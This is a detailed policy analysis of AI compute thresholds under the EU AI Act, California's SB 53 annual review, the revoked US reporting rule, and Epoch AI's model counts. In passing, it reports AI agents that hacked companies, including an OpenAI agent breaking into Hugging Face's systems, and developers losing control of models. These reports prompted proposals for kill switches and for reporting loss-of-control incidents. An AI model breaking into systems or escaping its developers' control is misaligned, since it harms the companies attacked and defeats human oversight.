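The omnibus then became law without changing the threshold. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI systems, but it did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Six days later the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can also fine a provider solely for refusing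 a request for information.

The Commission started by sending such requests. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, according to *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24.

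Virkkunen's figures do not show how many models are in the systemic-risk class, because ten companies can have many more than ten models above the threshold. But they show that the Commission can concentrate on the leading developers without changing the threshold. A low threshold is therefore less of a problem for officials than for the companies just above it, which have the same legal duties whether or not the Commission focuses on them.

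The tentative 2026 date now looks very hard to meet. Even if both Parliament and the Council waived the waiting period, a draft published in December would be unlikely to produce a new threshold before March 2027.

### Possible reasons for the delay

MLex's reporting directly supports one reason, which explains only part of the delay. In July 2025 Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of the omnibus, its wider simplification of digital law. He also noted that the Commission could revise the threshold on its own, which may explain that preference. Parliament and the Council could have rewritten the number in the omnibus or traded it for concessions elsewhere, but they can only accept or reject a delegated act. The omnibus was also controversial. Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird told Armangau that she expected resistance, partly because the process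 bypassed the usual impact assessments.

Keeping the two apart was sensible, since the omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force and an ordinary delegated act might take five. But this reason explains only why the omnibus did not change the threshold. The Commission could have adopted a delegated act during those eight months.

#### Evidence on both sides

Regnier's statement shows that the Commission saw evidence for both a higher and a lower figure. He did not give this as a reason to wait, but it is reasonable to infer that it contributed to the delay. Raising or lowering the figure would make one of his two problems worse, and the Commission would have to defend the change to governments, companies and possibly a court. If the Commission keeps the current figure, nobody has to sign a decision, and both problems still get worse, but more slowly.

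This reason was strongest in early 2025. By the autumn the Commission had its guidelines and the JRC studies, and it had always been able to designate an efficient model individually. If it still found the evidence too mixed to act on, it could have published its assessment and asked for comments on several possible thresholds.

#### Predictability

In his April 2026 commentary, the journalist Bertuzzi presented the threshold as a test of how the law's adaptability fits with legal predictability. The Commission does not appear to have given predictability as its own reason for waiting.

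Predictability is a good argument against lowering the threshold shortly before enforcement. Companies that had planned training runs to stay below 10^25 could have faced new duties with little time to prepare. The argument is much weaker against raising the threshold, which would mostly release companies from duties and which their own lobby group was asking for. Some might have spent money on unnecessary compliance, but they would hardly be worse off than if the duties had stayed. A better version of the argument is that a first change would lead companies to expect more, and those near the threshold might delay compliance in the hope of another increase.

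#### Workload and the lack of a deadline

The Commission had a lot of other work on the AI Act, and some of it was late. According to Simmons & Simmons, it missed a legal deadline in early February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Revising the compute threshold has no legal deadline, so the Commission had an obvious reason to postpone it.

The law is stricter about some other updates. For example, the Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year, according to a Q&A from the German legal institute ITM (2025). A similar duty for the threshold would at least have forced officials to state each year whether 10^25 was still appropriate.

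Limited staffing may also have contributed to the delay, although no official has said so. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began. That is fewer than four for each of the roughly ten companies that later received questions about safety. A small team is also a reason to raise the threshold, because fewer models would then need supervision, but staff would have to draft the change before it saved them any work.

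#### Politics

Fear of a veto by member states does not convincingly explain why the EU has not raised the threshold. An objection in the Council needs governments representing 65% of the EU's population, and France and Germany together account for about a third of that population. If both backed an increase, its opponents would need almost every other government. Whether Parliament would object is harder to predict.

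Raising the threshold may have become politically harder in the summer of 2026. Enforcement began shortly after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October Virkkunen warned that fierce competition could lead companies to release products without enough testing, and said that some developers had been unable to control their own systems. A higher threshold would have removed some models from mandatory evaluation, which would have been hard to announce at that time even if the companies responsible for the incidents were still covered. These events cannot explain why the threshold was not raised in 2025, when the political mood favoured deregulation.

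Delay in changing the figure will probably become a bigger problem in August 2027, when the grace period for models released before August 2025 ends. Providers of those models will then have to meet the full set of duties or withdraw the models, unless the Commission has raised the figure or accepted their arguments for an exception.

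## How does California's annual review work?

Every year, the California Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to change the definitions in SB 53, including the figure of 10^26 operations. Only the Legislature can change them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and a bill based on it would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published a draft or a final report.

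The rules for the review are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. They name three definitions and say what each one should cover:

| Term | Current definition | What it should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Foundation models at the frontier of AI development |
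| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much compute on it | Developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates | Well-resourced frontier developers |

A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. The department can recommend a new number, a different kind of test or no change.

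The aim in the last column of the table favours raising the threshold as training runs grow and more models exceed it. Orrick reads the review as a response to this "scope creep". As in the EU, the same aim would justify lowering the threshold only if models below it matched the current leaders. Models that matched only older ones would not justify lowering it, even if they were dangerous.

The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation might then be needed. The annual review, as worded, is not the mechanism for addressing such models.

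The definition of a frontier developer also has two problems. A company that has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer permanently, even if its later models fall far behind those of other companies. The definition can also exclude both companies when one builds on the other's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. On a plain reading, the result is a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. Yet neither company has used 10^26 operations itself, so neither is a frontier developer subject to SB 53's duties. The department could recommend fixing both problems without changing the threshold.

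### The five factors

Section 22757.14 lists five things the department must consider. Most concern what kind of test California should use and give little guidance on whether the 10^26 threshold is too high or too low.

#### Federal and international thresholds

The department must consider similar thresholds for catastrophic risk in international standards and in federal law, regulations and guidance. If a federal law or regulation has adopted a definition, the department must align its recommendation with that definition, as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

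The review currently has little to align with. The federal order that first used 10^26 has ended, and the voluntary scheme of June 2026 rests on an executive order, which is arguably neither a law nor a regulation. California would struggle to copy the scheme's classified tests anyway, because developers cannot apply them to their own models.

If Congress adopted a compute threshold, the department's duty to align would lead it to recommend raising or lowering California's threshold towards the federal one. The exception for SB 53's purposes would still let the department reject a federal threshold so high that it left out leading models. The duty binds only the department, so the Legislature could ignore the federal threshold unless Congress also overrode state law.

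The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is the most obvious foreign comparison, and it supports lowering California's. It is debatable whether one jurisdiction's law counts as an "international standard". The department can consider the EU threshold but does not have to match it.

#### Input from stakeholders

The department must also weigh input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. This input could favor a higher or lower threshold, depending on who responds. Industry will probably ask for a higher threshold or a narrower definition. CCIA, the lobby group that wanted the EU to raise its threshold, also opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it.

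#### Knowing early

The department must consider how well a developer can tell, before it starts to train or deploy a model, whether the law will cover it. Where possible, the definition should let developers tell earlier.

The strongest reason in the statute to keep counting compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. California also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, which makes the estimate less certain because a developer may decide months later to do much more of it.

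The factor also weighs against a threshold that moves automatically with the largest known training run. Suppose California set its threshold at a tenth of that run. If the largest known run was 10^27, the threshold would be 10^26. If another developer then announced a run of 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and the law would no longer cover a company halfway through a run of 2 × 10^26. A state agency could avoid this by publishing a figure each January and keeping it for the year, but that would again give developers a fixed number, though a more recent one.

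#### Simplicity

The department must aim for a definition that is simple to apply. This favours a single number over a long list of criteria like the EU's Annex XIII, and weighs against complicated rules about which operations to count. SB 53 has nothing like the Commission's detailed guidance on synthetic data, and adding such guidance would make the definition more exact but harder to apply.

#### Outside verification

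Lastly, people other than the developer should be able to verify whether the law covers a model. Compute meets this criterion less well than its supporters might hope, since published accounts disagree. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26 operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model meets the threshold and that current training runs are several orders of magnitude below it.

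Brookings must be wrong about how far models are from the threshold, since Llama 3.1 405B had already used more than a third of 10^26 operations in 2024. Its estimate that the law covers five to eight companies is also hard to reconcile with its claim about models, because the law covers only companies that have at least started training a model above the threshold. Still, two research institutes disagree about whether any model qualifies, so outsiders cannot easily check the number.

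After release, a capability test could be easier to verify than compute, because anyone with access to the model could repeat it. The verifiability factor therefore supports using compute mainly when combined with the preference for finding out early whether the law applies, since planned compute is about the only thing an outsider could check before training.

### How lawmakers weakened the power

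California first considered letting an agency change the compute threshold in a bill that never became law. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the bill's definition of a "covered model" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original definition would have stayed in force until it acted.

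SB 1047 limited the agency's freedom. The agency could choose the compute figure for models made by fine-tuning a covered model, but the bill kept a minimum cost of $10 million, so lowering the compute figure would not have brought in cheaper modifications. The bill adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation automatically, while any change to the compute figures needed a regulation.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The expert group he then convened also wanted flexibility, and in its March 2025 draft it asked for thresholds that are "flexible and readily updated" (quoted in the law firm BCLP's *From veto to victory*). In the final version in June, the group also argued that size alone should not decide which models to regulate. It suggested also considering risk evaluations and a model's effects after release (Jackson,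 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*).

SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations, and for a while it included a power to update the compute threshold. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of the bill (*SB 53*, 2025), the 10^26 figure would have applied until 1 January 2027. From then on, the Attorney General could have replaced it by regulation and updated it every year. As in SB 1047, the old figure would have stayed in force until a regulation replaced it.

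The Attorney General would have had to weigh the same five factors, though the analysis mentions no duty to align with a federal definition. The regulation could have covered only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that smaller or less advanced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required the Attorney General to report promptly to the Legislature and propose a way to address that risk. Because bringing those developers under the law would still have taken new legislation, even this stronger version was much better suited to raising the threshold than to lowering it.

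Before the final votes, lawmakers replaced the power with an annual report by the Department of Technology. The September analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the power's removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The section on the annual report contains no duty to warn the Legislature about smaller developers, so the concern about them appears only in the bill's findings.

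Lawmakers made the 10^26 threshold harder to change, and another change on the list made the law depend on it more heavily. The July version of the bill applied to any developer that had trained at least one model above 10^26 operations, and its duties extended to that developer's other foundation models. The final law covers only models above the threshold. For example, if a large company distils a frontier model into a small one using 10^24 operations, the July version would have required a transparency report for the small model, but the final law does not.

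Legislators had a respectable reason to keep the decision about the threshold, because it determines who has to obey the law and they are more directly accountable for that choice than a department is. But the Legislature could have kept some control without requiring a new statute for each change, for example by allowing changes by regulation only within a set range.

A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, returned to the earlier approach. One of its criteria was training with more than 10^26 operations, or any adjusted figure a commission set by regulation.

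### From a report to a new number

The report has no legal effect by itself. The Legislature does not have to vote on it, hold a hearing or explain why it has not acted. To change the law, a legislator has to introduce a bill, and both houses and the governor have to approve it.

Under California's usual calendar, legislators introduce bills by late February, both houses finish in mid-September and the governor decides by about mid-October. Ordinary laws then take effect on the following 1 January. A report delivered on 1 January 2027 could therefore lead to a new threshold on 1 January 2028. If the bill stalled in 2027 but passed in 2028, the new threshold would apply from 1 January 2029.

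Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, 2025). The law followed the ordinary calendar and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

The evidence behind a change could be well over twelve months old by the time the change applies. The department set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for outside input, 19 months before a new threshold could ordinarily apply. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as it did up to 2024, it would grow about 9- to 13-fold in those 19 months, which is roughly the difference between the EU's threshold and California's. The department can add newer evidence of its own. It can also recommend a threshold that allows for expected growth, but it would then have to forecast a trend that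 may be slowing.

The Legislature can act faster by passing an urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house and takes effect as soon as the governor signs it. The state constitution reserves these bills for the immediate preservation of public peace, health or safety. Lawmakers could justify lowering the threshold on those grounds after a serious incident involving a model below 10^26, but it would be much harder to justify raising it if the main effect was to relieve companies of paperwork.

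Legislators can also change the compute threshold without waiting for the department, and they can rewrite a proposal as it moves through the two houses. Between July and September 2025, they raised SB 53's revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million. A recommendation of 10^27 could likewise become 3 × 10^26, or 10^26 with new exceptions.

### What the department has done so far

The California Department of Technology posted the three definitions and the five factors on a web page. Anyone could comment on each definition through an online form until the June deadline. The department also planned information sessions on how to submit input and offered a mailing list. Section 22757.14 does not require the department to publish a draft or invite comments on one, so the public may not learn its views until the final report.

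The State of California's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in early August 2026, but the deadline was still nearly five months away.

The form is seriously limited as a source of evidence because the department told people not to submit confidential or proprietary information and warned that it might publish every response under the sender's name. Many developers treat their training compute as a trade secret, so the people who know best which models are close to 10^26 could not say so on the form. Section 22757.14 gives the department no power to demand the figures.

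Other parts of SB 53 will supply only some of what is missing. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year of the serious AI incidents reported to it, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. The first summaries will arrive too late for the department's first report. They will also contain little about models below the threshold, because the law requires developers to report incidents only for frontier models and merely encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving other models. A serious incident caused by a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be evidence for lowering the threshold, but the state might never receive a report of it.

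### The governor's separate review

Another part of the state government has meanwhile been working on much larger changes to the law. In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked several companies, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency to study amendments to the state's AI safety laws. The Department of Technology belongs to the same agency. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) named four ideas to study:

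- placing independent auditors inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
- having independent organisations verify the safety documents that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include more cases in which developers lose control of a model

The list was a minimum, but it did not include the definition of a frontier model. The Governor of California's announcement of the results on 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), does not include a new compute figure among its proposals either. Those proposals go further than the order and would give the state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The experts also want developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate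 AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

These proposals could make the 10^26 threshold far more important. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and a company just above the threshold can manage that. If crossing the threshold also meant resident auditors and a tested shutdown mechanism, a company near it would have a strong reason to stay below it, and the state would have a stronger reason to set it correctly. The announcement also calls for baseline standards for all AI companies, which would not depend on the threshold if they applied to everyone, but the executive order tied the auditors and the shutdown mechanism to frontier developers and frontier models.

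A bill on these proposals would also be a convenient place for a new definition. CalMatters reported that legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The department's report is due just as that work begins.

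### If the states move apart

New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used the same threshold as California's SB 53, 10^26 operations, but covered different models because it also required a compute cost above $100 million. It separately covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost exceeded $5 million, which would have included some efficient models that SB 53 leaves out. Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53, in part by adopting that law's $500 million revenue test.

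No state can change another's threshold. A state agency can't override a number in a statute unless the legislature has given it that power, though an agency that writes the detailed rules may be able to decide how developers count their operations. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations, a developer with a model trained with 3 × 10^26 would still have to comply in any state that kept 10^26. Since developers generally release the same model nationwide, the developer would avoid some California filings but little of the underlying work.

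If California alone lowered its threshold to 10^25, developers would have to publish transparency reports for many more models, and people in every state could read them. One large state can therefore tighten the rules for much of the country, but companies get real relief only if all the states with such laws raise their thresholds.

Section 22757.14 does little to keep state thresholds aligned. The department must consider federal and international thresholds, but the list of factors does not mention other states' laws. The department could still consider those laws as evidence of a "widely accepted" national standard, or if officials in New York or Illinois submitted comments. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's system for years. Because other states are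 copying the design, a new threshold in California would also press their legislatures to decide whether to follow.

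## What did the 2025 rescission of the US reporting rule end?

The rescission mainly ended an instruction to the Commerce Department. When President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the department had surveyed AI companies once and had proposed, but not adopted, a regulation requiring regular reports. The 10^26 figure lost its legal force that day, and the department no longer had a duty to update it. The power to demand information from AI companies survived because it comes from a 1950 statute. As of early December 2026, no federal law or regulation since the revocation appears to have set a compute threshold for AI models or barred states from using one.

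### What the order required

President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety.

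Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from sophisticated attackers, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they guarded those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results on whether the model could help make biological weapons, exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

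A developer can't apply that definition to a model it hasn't trained yet. Section 4.2(b) therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The order set interim figures but no deadline for replacing them and no limit on how far the Secretary could raise or lower them.

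| What the figure applied to | Interim figure in the 2023 order | Commerce's September 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | Unchanged |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | Unchanged, but in a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, with network links above 100 gigabits per second, in a single data centre | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links above 300 gigabits per second and no single-site condition |

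The cluster threshold measures speed, and 100,000 H100 chips would reach it at about 10^15 FLOP/s each. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would perform 10^26 operations, the model threshold, in about a month. A developer could also cross the model threshold with a cluster too small to report. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would take about six months at the same efficiency.

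Section 4.2(c) also used the 10^26 threshold. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented their computers to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. This provision relied on the president's emergency economic powers, whereas the reports from developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute meant to ensure that industry can supply the military.

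### One survey and an unfinished rule

Companies filed reports at least once. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls and industry surveys, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In its proposed regulation of September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), BIS wrote that it had collected information through this survey, but it did not disclose how many companies had answered or what they had reported. The Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential unless the president finds that withholding them would harm the national defence.

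The proposal would have turned the survey into a regular duty. Every quarter, a company would have had to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was carrying out or planned within the next six months. Clusters above the limit would have required the same notice. BIS would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the weights and test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

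BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The range is strangely wide for an agency that had already surveyed the industry, though it may have been protecting confidential answers. BIS also wrote that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the reports would have been most useful as advance notice of models that companies were about to train.

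BIS invited comments on the figures but proposed to keep 10^26. It also proposed changing the cluster definition. The faster network requirement would have excluded some clusters, while dropping the single-site condition would have brought in others. BIS hinted that later updates might raise the thresholds. It expected more companies to cross them as AI advanced, and said that updating them might limit the number of additional companies affected, which only a higher threshold would do. The European Commission has given no comparable indication for its own figure.

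The draft was less precise about what to count. It defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, and gave pretraining and reinforcement learning as examples. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that these were two runs, each below the threshold. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by counting compute from later training together with the original run's.

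It was also unclear which models the threshold covered. BIS wrote in its explanation that it meant to cover dual-use foundation models, but the draft regulation applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26. Under that wording, the developer of a very large weather model would have had to notify BIS, although the same model would fall outside the EU's systemic-risk class.

### Abolished in a day

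The revocation was entry (ggg) in a long list of cancelled orders in Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*. A president can revoke a predecessor's order by signing a new one, without consultation or a vote. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of "global AI dominance", and to grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime.

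Commerce had little to undo, because the regulation was only a proposal and bound nobody. The department does not appear to have published a final version or a withdrawal notice. Proposed regulations do not expire automatically, so this one may still be formally pending, but in practice it has lapsed. The proposal cites Order 14110 as part of its legal authority, and BIS presented the whole proposal as a way of carrying out that order, so Commerce would probably have to start again with a new justification.

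Commerce also used a compute threshold in a January 2025 export rule that restricted sales of AI chips and some models' weights (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). In May, it announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

A finished reporting regulation would normally have been harder to remove than an executive order, because an agency that wants to repeal a regulation generally has to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons that will hold up in court. But comments on BIS's proposal did not close until 11 October 2024, and the Congressional Review Act allowed the Congress that met in January 2025 to cancel regulations completed since about the middle of August. Cancelling a regulation this way takes a simple majority in each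 house and the president's signature, and the agency then cannot issue a substantially similar one unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. If BIS had finished the regulation before Biden left office, supporters of reporting might therefore have ended up worse off than they did without one.

The executive order set the threshold on the day Biden signed it, and within three months Commerce was demanding answers from companies. The Secretary could have changed the figure after consulting four other officials, without the EU's objection period or a vote in a legislature. Yet the figure stayed the same for almost 15 months, until the next president abolished it with one signature. California's identical figure is much harder to update, but it is still in force.

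### The power to ask again

BIS did not need Order 14110 to survey AI companies. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This explicitly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The earlier Executive Order 13603 delegated this power to Commerce. A future administration could therefore survey AI companies again, with or without a compute threshold, without asking Congress first.

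The government still uses its section 705 power. In November 2026 the Pentagon and Commerce began using it to survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026).

The power does depend on Congress renewing the Act, because section 705 is not among the four sections that the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists as never expiring. Most of the Act's powers expired on 30 September 2025 (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, *Defense Production Act Lapse*, 2025). Congress extended them in November to 30 January 2026, and later to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A House committee approved a bill to modernise the Act by 41 votes to 0, but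 in August the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* still gave September as the expiry date for most of the Act's powers.

Congress has presumably extended the Act again, because the government still uses it. The November survey relies on one of the Act's powers, and the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a regulation scheduled for publication on 4 December, relies on another. If the extension was part of the stopgap law that funds the government, it could expire with that law on 11 December 2026.

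Section 705 is only a power to collect information, so on its own it could not support a duty like the EU's to reduce a model's risks, or let Commerce delay a release. The information must also serve the purposes of the Act. BIS argued in 2024 that military suppliers would build AI models into their products, and that the government needed to know whether those models were available, reliable and secure. It added that the defence industry had to prepare for enemies using such models.

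This argument is strongest for models that military suppliers might buy, and weaker for models with no likely defence use, for which the government would have to rely on the danger of misuse. A company could object that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies, not to regulate AI safety. The government could answer that section 705 covers "any person" and gives the president broad discretion. No court appears to have settled the question for AI reports.

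### Federal measures since the revocation

The Trump administration's voluntary scheme for frontier models, set out in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, uses no compute figure. It relies on classified tests, which officials had until 1 August to develop, that are meant to identify models by their ability to carry out cyber operations. The order asks developers to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies.

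An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. The White House pulled that draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

The 2026 scheme does not replace the early notice that BIS would have received under the 2024 proposal, up to six months before a large training run started. It tests models when they are nearly ready for release. Testing is a better way to find out whether a particular model is dangerous, but it comes too late to check how well the developer protected the model during training. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow. It notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access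 to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so federal officials have acted against an individual model without any compute threshold.

Members of Congress have proposed mandatory rules. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency and security testing for frontier models. Neither appears to have become law, and the Congressional Research Service describes both without mentioning a compute figure.

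A federal law overriding state AI rules would be a larger threat to the remaining American thresholds. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking his advisers to draft legislation overriding many of them. The order alone could not repeal a state law, so California's threshold stayed in force.

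Congress could use the annual defence bill to set a federal threshold or to override state laws. The House passed its version in July 2026, but the Senate had not taken the bill up by late October, and AI was among the subjects still to be negotiated, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). A broad override with no federal standard would leave developers with no compute threshold anywhere in the United States. If Congress instead set a threshold in the law, only another act of Congress could change it, unless the law let an agency do so.

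## How many models cross the thresholds, and is training compute still growing?

By mid-2025, outside researchers had identified 33 models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and two above California's threshold of 10^26. Forecasts from that spring imply that about 77 models will exceed the EU threshold and 24 to 30 will exceed California's by the end of 2026. Nobody outside the companies can check those forecasts, because developers of the leading closed models of 2026 keep the details private and there are no good public estimates of the compute used to train them. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but the largest known run dates from 2025.

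### The tally

Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP among recent releases from the big laboratories, the top models in common test rankings, and the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. The earliest model on its list is GPT-4, from 2023. Epoch AI estimates that two models exceed 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold. They are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model may be below the threshold.

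The 33 models come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The other developers include Mistral, Huawei and the oil company Saudi Aramco. A regulator that supervises every model above 10^25 FLOP therefore deals with far fewer companies than models.

Epoch AI is fairly sure of its estimate for nine of the 33. It has rough estimates for 14, and for the other ten it made informed guesses based on the model's performance and its developer's resources. It also found 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be, so the true total could have been as high as 55.

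The total also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned versions separately, yet OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 each have their own entry. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built all three on the same pretrained model. If that is right, Epoch's list includes the same large pretraining run three times. The Commission might treat the three as one model, since its guidelines count later training by the same provider toward the original model.

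### Why a twofold error matters

When a developer publishes enough detail, outsiders can calculate training compute from the model's size and the amount of training text, or from the chips used and the training time. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods' estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs.

Developers of closed models usually publish neither set of numbers. For some of these models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. For each test, it uses models whose compute it knows to fit a curve of how scores rise with compute. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the closed model's score and takes the median. It includes only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, because less efficient ones would make the estimate for a new model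 too high.

Epoch AI tested this method on models whose training compute it already knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put two models above the EU threshold that are actually below it. It gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, about three times the true figure of 6.3 × 10^24.

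An error of this size matters only for models near a threshold. Grok-3 would still be above 10^26 if its true figure were half the estimate. But nine of the 25 listed models with a compute estimate are below 2 × 10^25, so halving their estimates would put them under the EU threshold. Epoch AI rates five of those nine estimates as low-precision.

Estimates of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 fall on both sides of California's threshold. The list gives it 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The commentator tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. Using the list's figure for GPT-4, that is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the threshold. Outside analysts can't tell which estimate is closer to the true figure, which OpenAI knows.

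The test-score method also fails for reasoning models. They get some of their performance from inference compute, so a high score no longer indicates a particular amount of training compute. Most of the leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, and their developers disclose too little for the direct methods to be used instead.

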